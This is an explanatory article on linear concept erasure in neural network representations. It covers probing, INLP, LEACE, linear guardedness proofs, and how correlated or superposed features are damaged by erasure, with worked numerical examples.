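# Spurious Correlations and the Limits of Linear Concept Removal

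## Removing a property from a model's internal representations

Concept erasure methods delete information about a chosen property from the numbers that a neural network computes internally. The property may be a word's part of speech, the tense of a sentence or the gender of the person a text describes. In fairness work, researchers use erasure to try to prevent a classifier from taking gender or race into account when it ranks job applicants. Researchers also use it to study how models work. If a language model predicts words worse once tense is erased from its internal state, it presumably relied on tense, though this inference is only reliable if the method erases tense accurately.

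### Representations and linear probes

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, for the whole input or for each word in it. This list is called the representation. It is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. A single number rarely has a meaning that a person could name, so researchers look for properties in combinations of numbers.

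Researchers' usual tool is the probe, a separate classifier that learns to predict a property from representations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the set-up. Researchers run labelled texts through a trained model, record the representations at one layer, and train the probe to map each representation to its label, without changing the model.

A linear probe is the simplest kind of probe. It multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose each representation has two numbers, the probe's weights are (3, 4), and a total above zero means "plural". A noun at (2, 1) gets 3×2 + 4×1 = 10, so the probe labels it plural, while a noun at (−1, −2) gets −11 and is labelled singular. On a graph, the weights are an arrow from the origin to (3, 4), and the boundary between the two labels is the line through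 the origin perpendicular to the arrow.

### Presence and use

High probe accuracy shows that the representation contains information about the property, but not that the model uses it. As Belinkov points out, the probe is trained separately from the model, and the model's later layers may ignore the information the probe detects.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether a probe can find a property that a model does not need for its task. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a dataset of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they kept some 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it could not help a model choose an answer. They trained models on the pairs, then trained a small neural network to predict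 tense from the models' representations of sentences in both tenses. For one model, this probe reached 82.8 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. It reached 82.9 percent when the same model architecture was trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses.

Much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy fell to about 63 percent, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training. Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task on strings of letters and inserted the letter c into a random half of them, so its presence was unrelated to the correct answer. A probe still identified the strings containing c with accuracy well above chance.

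In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a linear probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's representations into 16,384 learned directions and ranked these in two ways, by how closely each aligns with the probe's weights and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to it. The top 100 directions in each ranking had 12 in common. Deleting 16 directions that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 percent of the model's answers, compared with 6 percent for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1 percent for 16 random ones. On statements that weren't used in the ranking, the gap between the first two groups was narrower (12.2 against 8.5 percent). The directions that ranked high only for the probe therefore had some effect, but alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which directions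 drove the model's answers.

### Projection and INLP

Since accuracy leaves the question open, researchers turned to intervention: take the information out of the representation, let the rest of the network run, and see what changes. The basic operation is projection, which deletes one direction. For a representation h and probe weights w, it computes

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

where w·h is the probe's weighted sum and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the example above ‖w‖² is 25, so the noun at (2, 1) moves to (2, 1) − (10/25)(3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The noun at (−1, −2) moves to (0.32, −0.24). The weighted sum is now zero for both, and the probe can no longer tell them apart. On paper, every point has slid parallel to the arrow until it hit the boundary line. Mathematicians call this line the null space of the probe: the set of all points for which its weighted sum is zero. Distances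 along the line survive, and no other way of moving the points onto it would shift them less.

Projecting out a probe's direction disables that probe but need not remove the property from the representation. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical network that stores a label y twice, so that h = (y, y). If the probe uses only the first number, projection leaves (0, y), and a new probe can recover y exactly from the second. Retrained probes also recover properties in trained networks. In one small model that tracks whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, a probe scored 98.7 percent before its direction was projected out, and a retrained probe scored 98.8 percent afterwards. Across 60 combinations of task, model and training run, retrained probes came within two percentage points of the original accuracy in 58.

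Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, therefore repeats the operation:

1. Record the representations of many labelled examples at the chosen layer.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the labels.
3. Project all the representations onto the null space of that probe.
4. Train a new probe on the projected representations, and project again.
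5. Stop when a new probe does about as well as always naming the most common label.

Each round deletes one direction when the property has two values. If there are more, the probe has a row of weights for each value, and a round can delete as many directions as there are rows. Each new probe is trained on data that no longer contain the earlier directions, so its weights are orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The rounds therefore combine into a single matrix P, and multiplying any representation by P removes every direction the probes used.

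The stopping point depends on the data. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) stopped once a probe's accuracy on held-out examples was within one percentage point of the majority rate, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. In their data for coarse part of speech, the most common of twelve tags covers 31.76 percent of words, so the loop ends when a probe scores below about 33 percent. In an earlier test by Ravfogel and colleagues on word vectors, a linear classifier initially separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds, accuracy was 49.3 percent.

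INLP is a linear eraser, a linear or affine map that stops linear probes from predicting the labels. Later erasers, such as least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), do this in one calculation instead of a loop.

Elazar and colleagues used this tool to develop a method of inference called amnesic probing. If a model uses a property for a task, removing the property from its representations should make the model worse at the task. If removal makes little or no difference, the property contributes little to how the model solves the task.

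They studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They chose INLP over adversarial training, an older removal method, because adversarial training changes the model's weights and they wanted to study the model as it was. They found that probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property would hurt the model's performance.

### What the eraser is aimed at

"Removing the property" can mean four different things. In the sentence "The boy with the keys locks the door," the property could be the grammatical number of the subject.

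The *concept* is grammatical number, a fact about the sentence, such as that "boy" is singular. The *labels* are what a dataset records about the concept, and they can be wrong. For example, the tense labels that Ravichander and colleagues derived from a parser matched an existing set of labels in 89 percent of cases. *Concept features* are the parts of the representation that would change if "boy" were replaced with "boys" and nothing else were altered. This follows the definition in Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. *Correlated features* are parts of the representation that do not depend on the concept but still help to predict its labels in the data at hand. The number of the noun just before the verb, here "keys", can be such a feature. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues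 had to discard some of their Wikipedia sentences to make that number statistically independent of the subject's number.

INLP uses only representations and their labels. It trains a probe to predict the labels from any features that help, and its training objective has no term that separates concept features from correlated ones.

A model *uses* a concept if changing the concept features while keeping everything else fixed changes the output. To test this in the example, one would swap the features of a singular subject for those of a plural one and check whether the model now prefers "lock" to "locks".

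An erasure that tests for use has to meet two requirements, which Elazar and colleagues name completeness and selectivity. *Completeness* is how fully an intervention removes the concept. *Selectivity* is how far it leaves everything else unchanged. (The word has another sense in the probing literature. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use it for the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones, which is a fact about the probe and not about an erasure.)

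Canby and colleagues turned both requirements into scores between 0 and 1. They train a further set of probes on separate data and look at the probabilities these assign before and after the erasure. For a concept with k values,

completeness = 1 − (k/(k−1)) · δ

where δ is the total variation distance between the probe's probabilities after erasure and an even split. For two values, this distance is simply the difference in the probability of either one. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8, δ is 0.3 and completeness is 1 − 2×0.3 = 0.4. For selectivity they take a different property and measure how far its probabilities have moved, as a share of the furthest they could have moved. A shift from 0.9 to 0.7, where the largest possible shift is 0.9, gives 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78.

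INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity when removing subject number from BERT's final layer, at the setting that best balanced the two. Every subject in an English sentence has a number, so the probes used to check the removal had never been trained on vectors like those INLP produces. Canby and colleagues think this explains much of the low completeness score.

### Removing too much and removing too little

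Elazar and colleagues acknowledge in their closing discussion that INLP removes only linearly present information. They add that the probes can rely on arbitrary features that happen to correlate with the label, whether through a spurious correlation or because the representation really encodes the property. What INLP removes should therefore count "only as an approximation for the abstract information we are interested in", and they urge caution about causal readings of the results. They also doubt that a property can always be removed without removing anything else. A network may entangle part of speech with other properties of the text so that it has no separate part to delete, and if there is one, nobody has a sure way to find it.

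The caveat covers two problems that bias the experiment in opposite directions. The first is removing too much. If the probes pick up features correlated with the concept, the eraser deletes those too, and the model may get worse because it needed them. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the model uses the concept. Kumar and colleagues raise this objection to amnesic probing, arguing that the drop in accuracy after INLP can come from damage to features that the task needs.

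The opposite problem is removing too little. A concept may remain readable in some other form even when linear probes fail to find it. After the 35 rounds on word vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. Later layers of a model are also nonlinear, so they might recover what linear probes cannot. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this when they erased a property at one layer of BERT and occasionally found higher probe accuracy in later layers. If the concept survives in this way, the model's behaviour may not change, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that unchanged behaviour proves little even when the deletion works as intended, because the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the answer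 by another path.

An erasure can be both incomplete and unselective, and running INLP for more rounds does not fix these faults. Each extra round deletes another direction, which may contain information the model needs for other purposes. When Canby and colleagues strengthened the erasers and other interventions they tested, selectivity eventually fell in every case, and INLP did not reach high completeness at any strength.

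## What a linear eraser guarantees

INLP stops when a newly trained probe does about as well as guessing, but another probe might still find the label. Later erasers come with a proof that no linear probe can beat a constant guess on the data used to fit them. The proof depends only on the average representation of each class. Researchers have also used this dependence on class averages to derive the eraser that changes the representations least.

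### Linear guardedness

Researchers call this condition linear guardedness. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) introduced the general idea, defining a concept as guarded when no classifier in a chosen family can predict it from the representations. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which introduced least-squares concept erasure, gave a more general definition that later work has adopted.

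The definition compares linear predictors with constant predictors. A linear predictor computes b + Wx from a representation x, where W holds the weights and b is a fixed offset. A constant predictor has weights of zero, so it gives the same output for every example. For instance, if 70 percent of the subjects in a dataset are singular, it might assign every subject a 70 percent chance of being singular.

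A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. It is convex if the loss at the midpoint between two predictions never exceeds the average of their losses. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

Representations linearly guard a set of labels if no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant predictor, whichever convex loss one chooses. Belrose and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to each of two conditions that are much easier to check:

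- Every class has the same mean representation.
- Every number in the representation has zero covariance with the label.

### Why equal class means are enough

The proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, the average of its values at several points is at least its value at the average point. Squaring is convex, for example. The squares of 1 and 3 average 5, while the square of their average is 4.

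1. Take any linear predictor and work out its average loss within each class. Its overall loss is the average of these, weighted by class size.
2. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within a class is at least the loss of the class's average prediction.
3. Because the predictor is linear, the class's average prediction is the same as its prediction for the class mean μ, which is b + Wμ.
4. If all classes have the same mean, b + Wμ is the same for all of them. The predictor's loss is therefore at least that of a constant predictor that always outputs b + Wμ, and so at least that of the best constant predictor.

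Step 3 fails for nonlinear predictors because their average output for a class depends on how that class's representations are spread out as well as on their mean.

Conversely, if no linear predictor beats a constant one, the class means must be equal. Suppose the label is 0 or 1 and a share p of the examples have label 1. Under cross-entropy, the best constant predictor gives every example probability p of having label 1. At this predictor, where the weights are zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is p(μ − μ₁), where μ is the mean of all representations and μ₁ is the mean of those labelled 1. If the class means differ, so do μ and μ₁, and some small change in the weights lowers the loss, so a linear predictor beats the constant one.

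Let d be the difference between the two class means. The condition on covariance follows because the covariance between the representation and the label is p(1 − p)d, which is zero exactly when d is zero.

### Deriving LEACE

A linear eraser has the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix. It maps the mean difference d to Pd, so it achieves linear guardedness exactly when Pd = 0. Many matrices satisfy this condition. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) point out in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that it determines which directions the eraser removes but not where the eraser maps the points.

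The simplest choice is mean projection, which Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. It deletes d in the same way as INLP deletes a probe's weights:

x − d · (dᵀx)/(dᵀd)

LEACE instead picks the P and b that minimise the average squared distance between x and r(x). Let m be the mean of all representations and S their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each number in the representation and the covariance of each pair. LEACE then has three steps:

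1. Whiten the data by computing y = S^(−1/2)(x − m). The numbers in y have mean zero, variance one and no covariance with each other. The mean difference is now S^(−1/2)d.
2. Project out this direction, so that the class means of y coincide.
3. Unwhiten the result by multiplying it by S^(1/2) and adding m back.

Multiplying the steps out gives a single formula:

r(x) = x − d · (dᵀS⁻¹(x − m)) / (dᵀS⁻¹d)

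Rotating the whitened coordinates so that the first one lies along the whitened mean difference shows why this is the smallest possible change. After the rotation, only the first coordinate covaries with the label. Each number in the original representation is a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates, and so is each number that a linear eraser outputs. An output has zero covariance with the label only if its weight on the first coordinate is zero. The coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one, so the average squared change in an output equals the sum of the squared changes in its weights. This sum is smallest when the other weights don't change. The argument applies to each number in the representation separately, so LEACE remains the best choice even if changes to some numbers matter more than changes to others.

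Both LEACE and mean projection move every point parallel to d, but by different amounts. LEACE uses the weights S⁻¹d, which are proportional to those of the least-squares linear predictor of the label. It moves each point until this predictor's score is the same for all of them.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference with four points. Each point's first coordinate, x₁, is unrelated to the label, and its second is x₁ plus the label. The mean difference is d = (0, 2), and LEACE's formula simplifies to r(x) = (x₁, x₁).

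| Label | Original point | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Mean projection and LEACE both make the label unreadable. Mean projection sets the second number to zero, which moves the points by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces the second number with its best available estimate, x₁, which reduces that average to 1.

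If the data are already centred and whitened, S is the identity matrix, m is zero and the two formulas coincide. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved this in *MidSteer* to explain a common way of controlling generative models, in which developers suppress a behaviour by deleting a mean difference from the model's internal state. This technique is the same as LEACE on centred and whitened data, but changes the representations more than necessary on other data.

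Where an eraser moves the points matters only in some uses. Holsteg and colleagues proved that if researchers train a new linear classifier on the erased representations, with no penalty on large weights, all erasers that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions. If the classifier's weights stay frozen, the predictions generally differ. Amnesic probing leaves the model frozen, so its results can depend on the choice of eraser. Holsteg and colleagues also note that LEACE does not use information about the model's task. It keeps the average distance the points move small, but even a small move can destroy information needed for the task.

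### Why INLP deletes more

LEACE and mean projection each delete one direction for a concept with two values, and LEACE deletes at most k − 1 for a concept with k values. INLP usually deletes many more, because a probe's weights rarely point in the same direction as the mean difference. Suppose the weights are (3, 4) and the mean difference d is (1, 0). Projecting out the weights leaves a mean difference of (0.64, −0.48), which is 80 percent of its original length. A new probe can still use this difference to predict the concept, so INLP has to run another round.

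Haghighatkhah and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the probe used in the original INLP experiments, a support vector machine. Its weights depend on the points at the edges of the two classes and not on most of those inside, whereas every point contributes to the mean. They report that INLP needs 10 to 15 projections to remove gender from word vectors, while mean projection needs one.

They also found that the additional projections had effects unrelated to gender. Similarities between word vectors matched human similarity ratings better after INLP than after mean projection (a correlation of 0.489 against 0.373), but adding random projections after mean projection produced the same improvement.

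Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE reduced the accuracy of gender probes on BERT's representations of short biographies to chance by deleting one direction, while INLP failed to do so even after deleting 100. When they erased part of speech, which had 18 tags, from BERT, LEACE deleted 17 directions and INLP deleted 360. If a model gets worse after losing 360 directions, it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from losing the concept.

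### Limits of the guarantee

Even with linear guardedness, a nonlinear classifier can still recover the concept. For example, two classes can have the same mean but different spreads, and a classifier that measures distance from the mean can then separate them.

Even a linear classifier may remain accurate, because the guarantee covers convex losses and the error rate is not a convex loss. For example, a representation could be a single number that equals 1 for nine singular nouns and −9 for one other, and −1 for nine plural nouns and 9 for one other. Both classes have a mean of zero, so the number linearly guards the labels. The rule "singular if above zero" is still right for 18 of the 20 nouns. The two mistakes are far enough from the boundary that their convex loss cancels out the gains on the other 18.

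Haghighatkhah and colleagues recognised this weakness of mean projection, which arises because a few outliers can pull a class's mean away from most of its points. They designed an alternative, based on a multidimensional median, that guarantees a minimum number of misclassifications, but it takes too long to compute for vectors with hundreds of dimensions. On real word vectors, mean projection reduced linear classifiers' accuracy about as much as INLP did.

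Many studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the two groups have equal means. In the example above, the raw number has an AUROC of 0.81. A probe that minimises cross-entropy on the same data would still have an AUROC of 0.5, because the loss is lowest when every example gets the same output.

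The guarantee also applies only to the sample used to fit the eraser. LEACE estimates d, S and m from that sample, and a new sample will have slightly different class means. Researchers sometimes check an eraser by training a probe on the fitting data and confirming that its AUROC is close to 0.5. He et al. object that LEACE produces this result by construction, so it is not evidence about new data. Testing a probe on held-out examples does give such evidence, but only about that probe. Ravfogel et al. left open how closely guardedness on a finite sample carries over to the population.

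The guarantee also applies to the labels rather than to the concept they stand for. LEACE's formula contains only d, S and m, which all come from the representations and the labels. If two different properties had identical labels throughout a dataset, LEACE would produce the same eraser for both.

Exact linear erasure removes a feature completely even if it correlates only weakly with the target. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical example. One representation contains four independent features, and a second contains a copy of one of them and noisy versions of the other three. The goal is to remove two features from the first representation, the copied one and one that has a correlation of 0.7 with its noisy version. The other two should stay, because they have a correlation of only 0.3 with their noisy versions,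 which explain just 9 percent of their variance. Erasing everything linearly related to the second representation deletes all four, because linear guardedness requires zero covariance. Tello Ayala and colleagues prefer to remove only the directions whose correlation exceeds a threshold, which means giving up linear guardedness.

### Features that share a direction

An eraser can damage other features even if they are statistically independent of the concept. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) demonstrated this in *Hidden, Not Deleted* with small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Each input had 16 features, each present independently with probability 0.1 and, when present, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. The representation had only four numbers, so the features had to overlap, which is called superposition. The researchers placed two features, A and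 B, in exactly opposite directions on one axis, then trained the output layer to reconstruct all 16 features.

They fitted LEACE to erase the presence of B and passed the erased representations to the output layer. Across 30 networks, the average AUROC of the output for B fell from 0.853 to 0.502, and the average squared error of the output for A rose from 0.0203 to 0.0440. Always outputting zero for A would have given a slightly lower error, about 0.0413.

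LEACE deleted the right direction, but this damaged A because A was on the same line. Neither bad labels nor a spurious correlation can explain the damage, since the labels were correct and B was independent of everything else. Because of that independence, the mean difference that LEACE targets lay exactly along B's direction. Retraining only the output layer suppressed the output for B without harming A, but B remained in the representation, where a linear probe detected it with an AUROC of 0.867.

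Samanta and colleagues imposed this geometry, but it can also arise in training. They trained 1,200 autoencoders that learned their own directions. The directions for A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of the 240 runs where A and B occurred independently, and in 116 of the 240 where A and B never occurred together.

If two features have similar directions that are not on the same line, a linear map can delete one and keep the other, but it has to stretch something else. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the directions of A and B, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 or −1 if they lie on one line. Deleting B's direction by orthogonal projection shrinks A's contribution to √(1 − ρ²) of its length, or 44 percent when ρ is 0.9. Samanta and colleagues prove that a linear map that deletes B and leaves A untouched must stretch some vector by a factor of at least

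(1 − ρ²)^(−1/2)

A's direction is u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s, where v is B's direction, s is perpendicular to v, and all three vectors have length one. A linear map that sends v to zero and leaves u unchanged must produce all of u from √(1 − ρ²) s, so it stretches s by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). This factor is 1.15 when ρ is 0.5, 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and 7.1 when ρ is 0.99. Anything else along s, whether noise or another feature, grows by the same factor. If ρ is 1 or −1, no such map exists.

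In the four-point example, LEACE achieves this minimum. The unrelated feature x₁ contributes along (1, 1) and the label along (0, 1), so ρ is 0.71 and the bound is 1.41. LEACE leaves (1, 1) unchanged and stretches (1, 0) to (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as long. Mean projection doesn't stretch any vector, but it shortens (1, 1) to (1, 0).

LEACE preserves the other features in this way whenever the features are uncorrelated and none of their directions is a linear combination of the others. The second condition requires at least as many dimensions as features, so the autoencoders, which had 16 features in four dimensions, did not meet it.

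When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer of large language models in turn, the stretching made the representations at certain layers of some models grow until the computation failed. They fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector, whenever LEACE would have increased the total variance.

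## How correlated features are removed along with the concept

An eraser can also damage a feature that has its own direction, if that feature correlates with the concept's labels. Suppose a researcher wants to erase gender from a model that predicts people's professions from their biographies. If most nurses in the dataset are women and most surgeons are men, profession helps predict gender, so an eraser fitted to the gender labels will also delete some of the information about profession.

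Researchers already expected a probe to use correlated features that make it more accurate. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe may use them even when they do not improve its accuracy. In their setting, the concept features alone predict every label correctly, yet the probe still gives weight to features that do not depend on the concept. They worked out how this affects INLP and tested the prediction on classifiers they had trained not to use the concept.

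### Why a probe uses features it does not need

The proof is about maximum-margin probes. If a straight line can separate two classes perfectly, many slightly different lines usually can too. A maximum-margin probe uses the separating line that is farthest from the nearest point. That distance is the margin, and the points at exactly that distance are the margin points. The support vector machine in the original INLP experiments is a maximum-margin probe. A logistic probe also approaches the maximum-margin line if the classes are perfectly separable and it is trained long enough.

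Kumar and colleagues chose conditions that should make it easy for a probe to find the concept. The representation is frozen and centred on zero, the labels have two values, and three assumptions hold:

1. The representation splits cleanly into concept features and task features. The task features are the ones the model needs for its own task, and they do not depend on the concept.
2. The concept features alone separate the concept labels perfectly.
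3. Take the best probe that uses only the concept features, which they call the clean probe. At its margin points, the task features also separate the concept labels.

The correlation enters through the third assumption, which restricts only the margin points, and these may be just a handful of examples. Their Lemma 3.1 states that under these assumptions a maximum-margin probe gives the task features nonzero weight.

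Four data points are enough to show the effect. Each has a task feature m and a concept feature p, and its label is the sign of p.

| Label | (m, p) | Distance from the boundary, weights (0, 1) | Distance from the boundary, weights (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| +1 | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.41 |
| −1 | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| −1 | (1, −3) | 3 | 1.41 |

The clean probe, with weights (0, 1), classifies all four points correctly with a margin of 1. The probe with equal weights on m and p also classifies them correctly, with a margin of 1.41, the widest possible. Training therefore produces the second probe, which relies on m as much as on p. Yet m does not help predict the label across the four points, since it has the same sign as the label in two of them and the opposite sign in the other two. It receives weight only because its sign matches the label at (1, 1) and (−1,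 −1), the points closest to the clean probe's decision boundary.

The proof starts from the clean probe and moves a little weight to the task features. It multiplies the concept weights by a number α just below 1 and gives the task features a weight of √(1 − α²) times the length of the original weight vector, so the total length stays the same. If α is 0.99, the concept weights shrink by 1 percent, while the weight on the task features rises from zero to 14 percent of the original length.

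- At a margin point, the task features lie on the correct side, so this small loss buys a larger gain. The point (1, 1) moves from a distance of 1 to 0.99 + 0.14 = 1.13.
- Any other point was further away than the margin, so it can afford to lose some distance. The point (−1, 3) moves from 3 to 2.97 − 0.14 = 2.83.

For some α close enough to 1, every point is further from the boundary than the old margin, so the clean probe did not have the widest margin.

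If there is only one concept feature, the third assumption is necessary as well as sufficient. In the example, adding a point at (−1, 1) with label +1 would make the clean probe the best one. Real datasets may well contain such points, so the lemma does not show that every probe goes wrong in this way.

The same argument applies to a task classifier, which may use concept features even when the task features are all it needs, if the two are correlated in its training data. A researcher who wants a classifier that ignores the concept therefore has to choose its training data carefully.

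### What INLP does to the task features

INLP deletes the direction of the probe's weights. Suppose there is one task feature m and one concept feature p, and the probe's weights, scaled to length one, are (a, b). After the first round the features are

m′ = (1 − a²)m − ab·p

p′ = (1 − b²)p − ab·m

Kumar and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.2) that if a and b are both nonzero, m′ contains some of p and p′ contains some of m. They call this mixing. As a result, a frozen classifier that used only the task feature now responds to the concept too. In their illustration, a classifier initially judges profession without regard to gender, but after the first round it treats two people with the same profession differently. Later rounds cannot repair this because each one only applies another projection, which permanently discards a direction.

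In the extreme case where b is zero, the first round deletes the task feature and leaves the concept untouched. Kumar and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because a probe using only the task feature would have to separate the concept labels perfectly and with a wider margin than any probe that also uses the concept.

The theorem's second part shows that INLP can reduce the representations to zero after enough rounds. Each round shortens them if the new probe finds a direction in which they still vary.

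Both parts of the theorem apply to the four points above. Suppose the model's own task is to predict the sign of m, and its classifier reads only m. INLP's first round deletes the direction (0.71, 0.71). This moves (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the origin, where the classifier can no longer tell them apart, and moves the other two points to (−2, 2) and (2, −2). A new probe can still get three of the four labels right, so INLP runs a second round and deletes the only remaining direction. All four points are now at the origin, so the task classifier can't distinguish any of them, even though it never used p.

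Mean projection and LEACE would not harm the classifier here. Because m is unrelated to the label overall, the class means differ only in p, and both methods leave m unchanged. But correlations often affect the class means too, and then these methods are no safer than INLP.

### A worked example

Let the concept p and the task feature m each be +1 or −1 equally often, with m = p in 90 percent of cases. Independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to each. The task classifier uses only the sign of the noisy m, not p. It errs only when the noise pushes m past zero, two standard deviations away, so its accuracy is 97.7 percent.

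Among examples with p = +1, the average of m is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Among those with p = −1, it is −0.8. In (m, p) coordinates the class means are therefore (0.8, 1) and (−0.8, −1), and mean projection deletes the direction (0.8, 1). What survives is the coordinate at right angles to it:

s = (m − 0.8p) / 1.28

Here 1.28 is the length of the vector (1, −0.8). The noise in s still has a standard deviation of 0.5.

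| m | p | Share of examples | s without noise | Task accuracy before | Task accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | +0.156 | 97.7% | 62.3% |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.156 | 97.7% | 62.3% |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | +1.406 | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | −1.406 | 97.7% | 99.8% |

After the erasure, the classifier's input is s/1.28, which has the same sign as s. In the common cases, where m = p, the erasure has removed most of the difference between m = +1 and m = −1, so the noise often flips the sign. In the rare cases, where m ≠ p, the signal is nine times as large. Accuracy is 62.3 percent in the common cases and 99.8 percent in the rare ones, so overall accuracy is 0.9 × 62.3 + 0.1 × 99.8, or about 66 percent.

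The erasure also makes the classifier depend on the concept, p. Its input was m before the erasure and is now 0.61m − 0.49p. If m stays at +1 and p changes from +1 to −1, the probability that the classifier answers "+1" rises from 62.3 to 99.8 percent. A researcher using amnesic probing would see accuracy fall by 32 percentage points and wrongly conclude that the classifier had used p before the erasure.

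LEACE gives the same accuracy because it deletes the same direction, which in two dimensions again leaves only s. It moves the points to a different line, but the classifier's input is still a positive multiple of s, namely 0.79m − 0.63p. Retraining the task classifier would not help either, because no classifier can predict m from s better than by using the sign of s.

The damage depends on how often m and p agree. If they agree half the time, the class means differ only in p, and accuracy stays at 97.7%. Accuracy falls to 90.6% at 70% agreement, to 80.2% at 80%, and to 51.6% at 99%.

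Even a probe that finds the concept perfectly would not prevent INLP from removing m. Without the noise, the maximum-margin probe in this example uses only p, since m disagrees with p at some of the probe's margin points. INLP's first round then deletes p and leaves m intact. But m alone predicts the concept labels with 90 percent accuracy, far above the 50 percent at which INLP stops, so the second round deletes m. The problem therefore comes from the goal as well as the probe, because no eraser can keep m unchanged and also stop linear probes from predicting the concept labels while m correlates with them.

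The erasure does not even remove the concept completely. Without noise, the four combinations of m and p give four different values of s, so a nonlinear classifier can recover p exactly. p has the same sign as s when s is close to zero and the opposite sign otherwise.

### Tests with clean classifiers

The theory assumes simplified conditions, so Kumar and colleagues also tested INLP on trained networks. Because they did not know in advance whether an ordinary model uses a concept, they built clean classifiers, for which the answer is known, by training on examples that all had the same value of the concept. Ravichander and colleagues had used the same method, training models only on sentences in the past tense.

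| Dataset | Task | Concept | Training data for the clean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words such as "no" or "never" in the second sentence | Pairs without negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Tweets by women |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race, estimated from wording and location | Tweets with the label for white authors |
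| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | Sentences of one length |

They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on 10,000 examples from each of the three real datasets. For the synthetic text, they wrote 1,000 sentences of random words, lengthened some by adding the word "pad" ten times, and represented each sentence as the sum of its word vectors. They then froze the classifiers and ran INLP for about 20 rounds. If INLP removed only the concept, the classifiers' accuracy would not change.

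They repeated this with different degrees of correlation in the data used to fit INLP. They measured the correlation with κ, the share of examples in which the task label and the concept label agree. κ is 0.5 when the labels are unrelated and 1 when they always match. It is 0.9 in the worked example above.

On the synthetic text, task accuracy eventually fell to 50 percent at every value of κ, and it fell sooner when κ was higher. On MultiNLI it fell to chance at every value except 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets it ended below 60 percent, except at 0.5. Even a κ of 0.6, where the labels agree only slightly more often than chance, was enough to cause these drops. In all these cases, a researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifier used the concept.

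The probes' accuracy explains the collapse. On the real datasets, when κ was 0.5, probes predicted the concept no better than chance even before INLP began. Fine-tuning on a single value of the concept had apparently left no linear trace of it in the representation. At higher values of κ, probe accuracy rose in proportion to κ, although the representations came from the same clean classifiers. The probes were predicting the concept labels from the task features, so INLP deleted those features. The usual rule of stopping INLP when probe accuracy falls to chance would not have protected them, because accuracy stays above chance until the correlated features are gone.

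Kumar and colleagues found a similar fall in accuracy when they used BERT instead of RoBERTa, and when they retrained the task classifier after every round.

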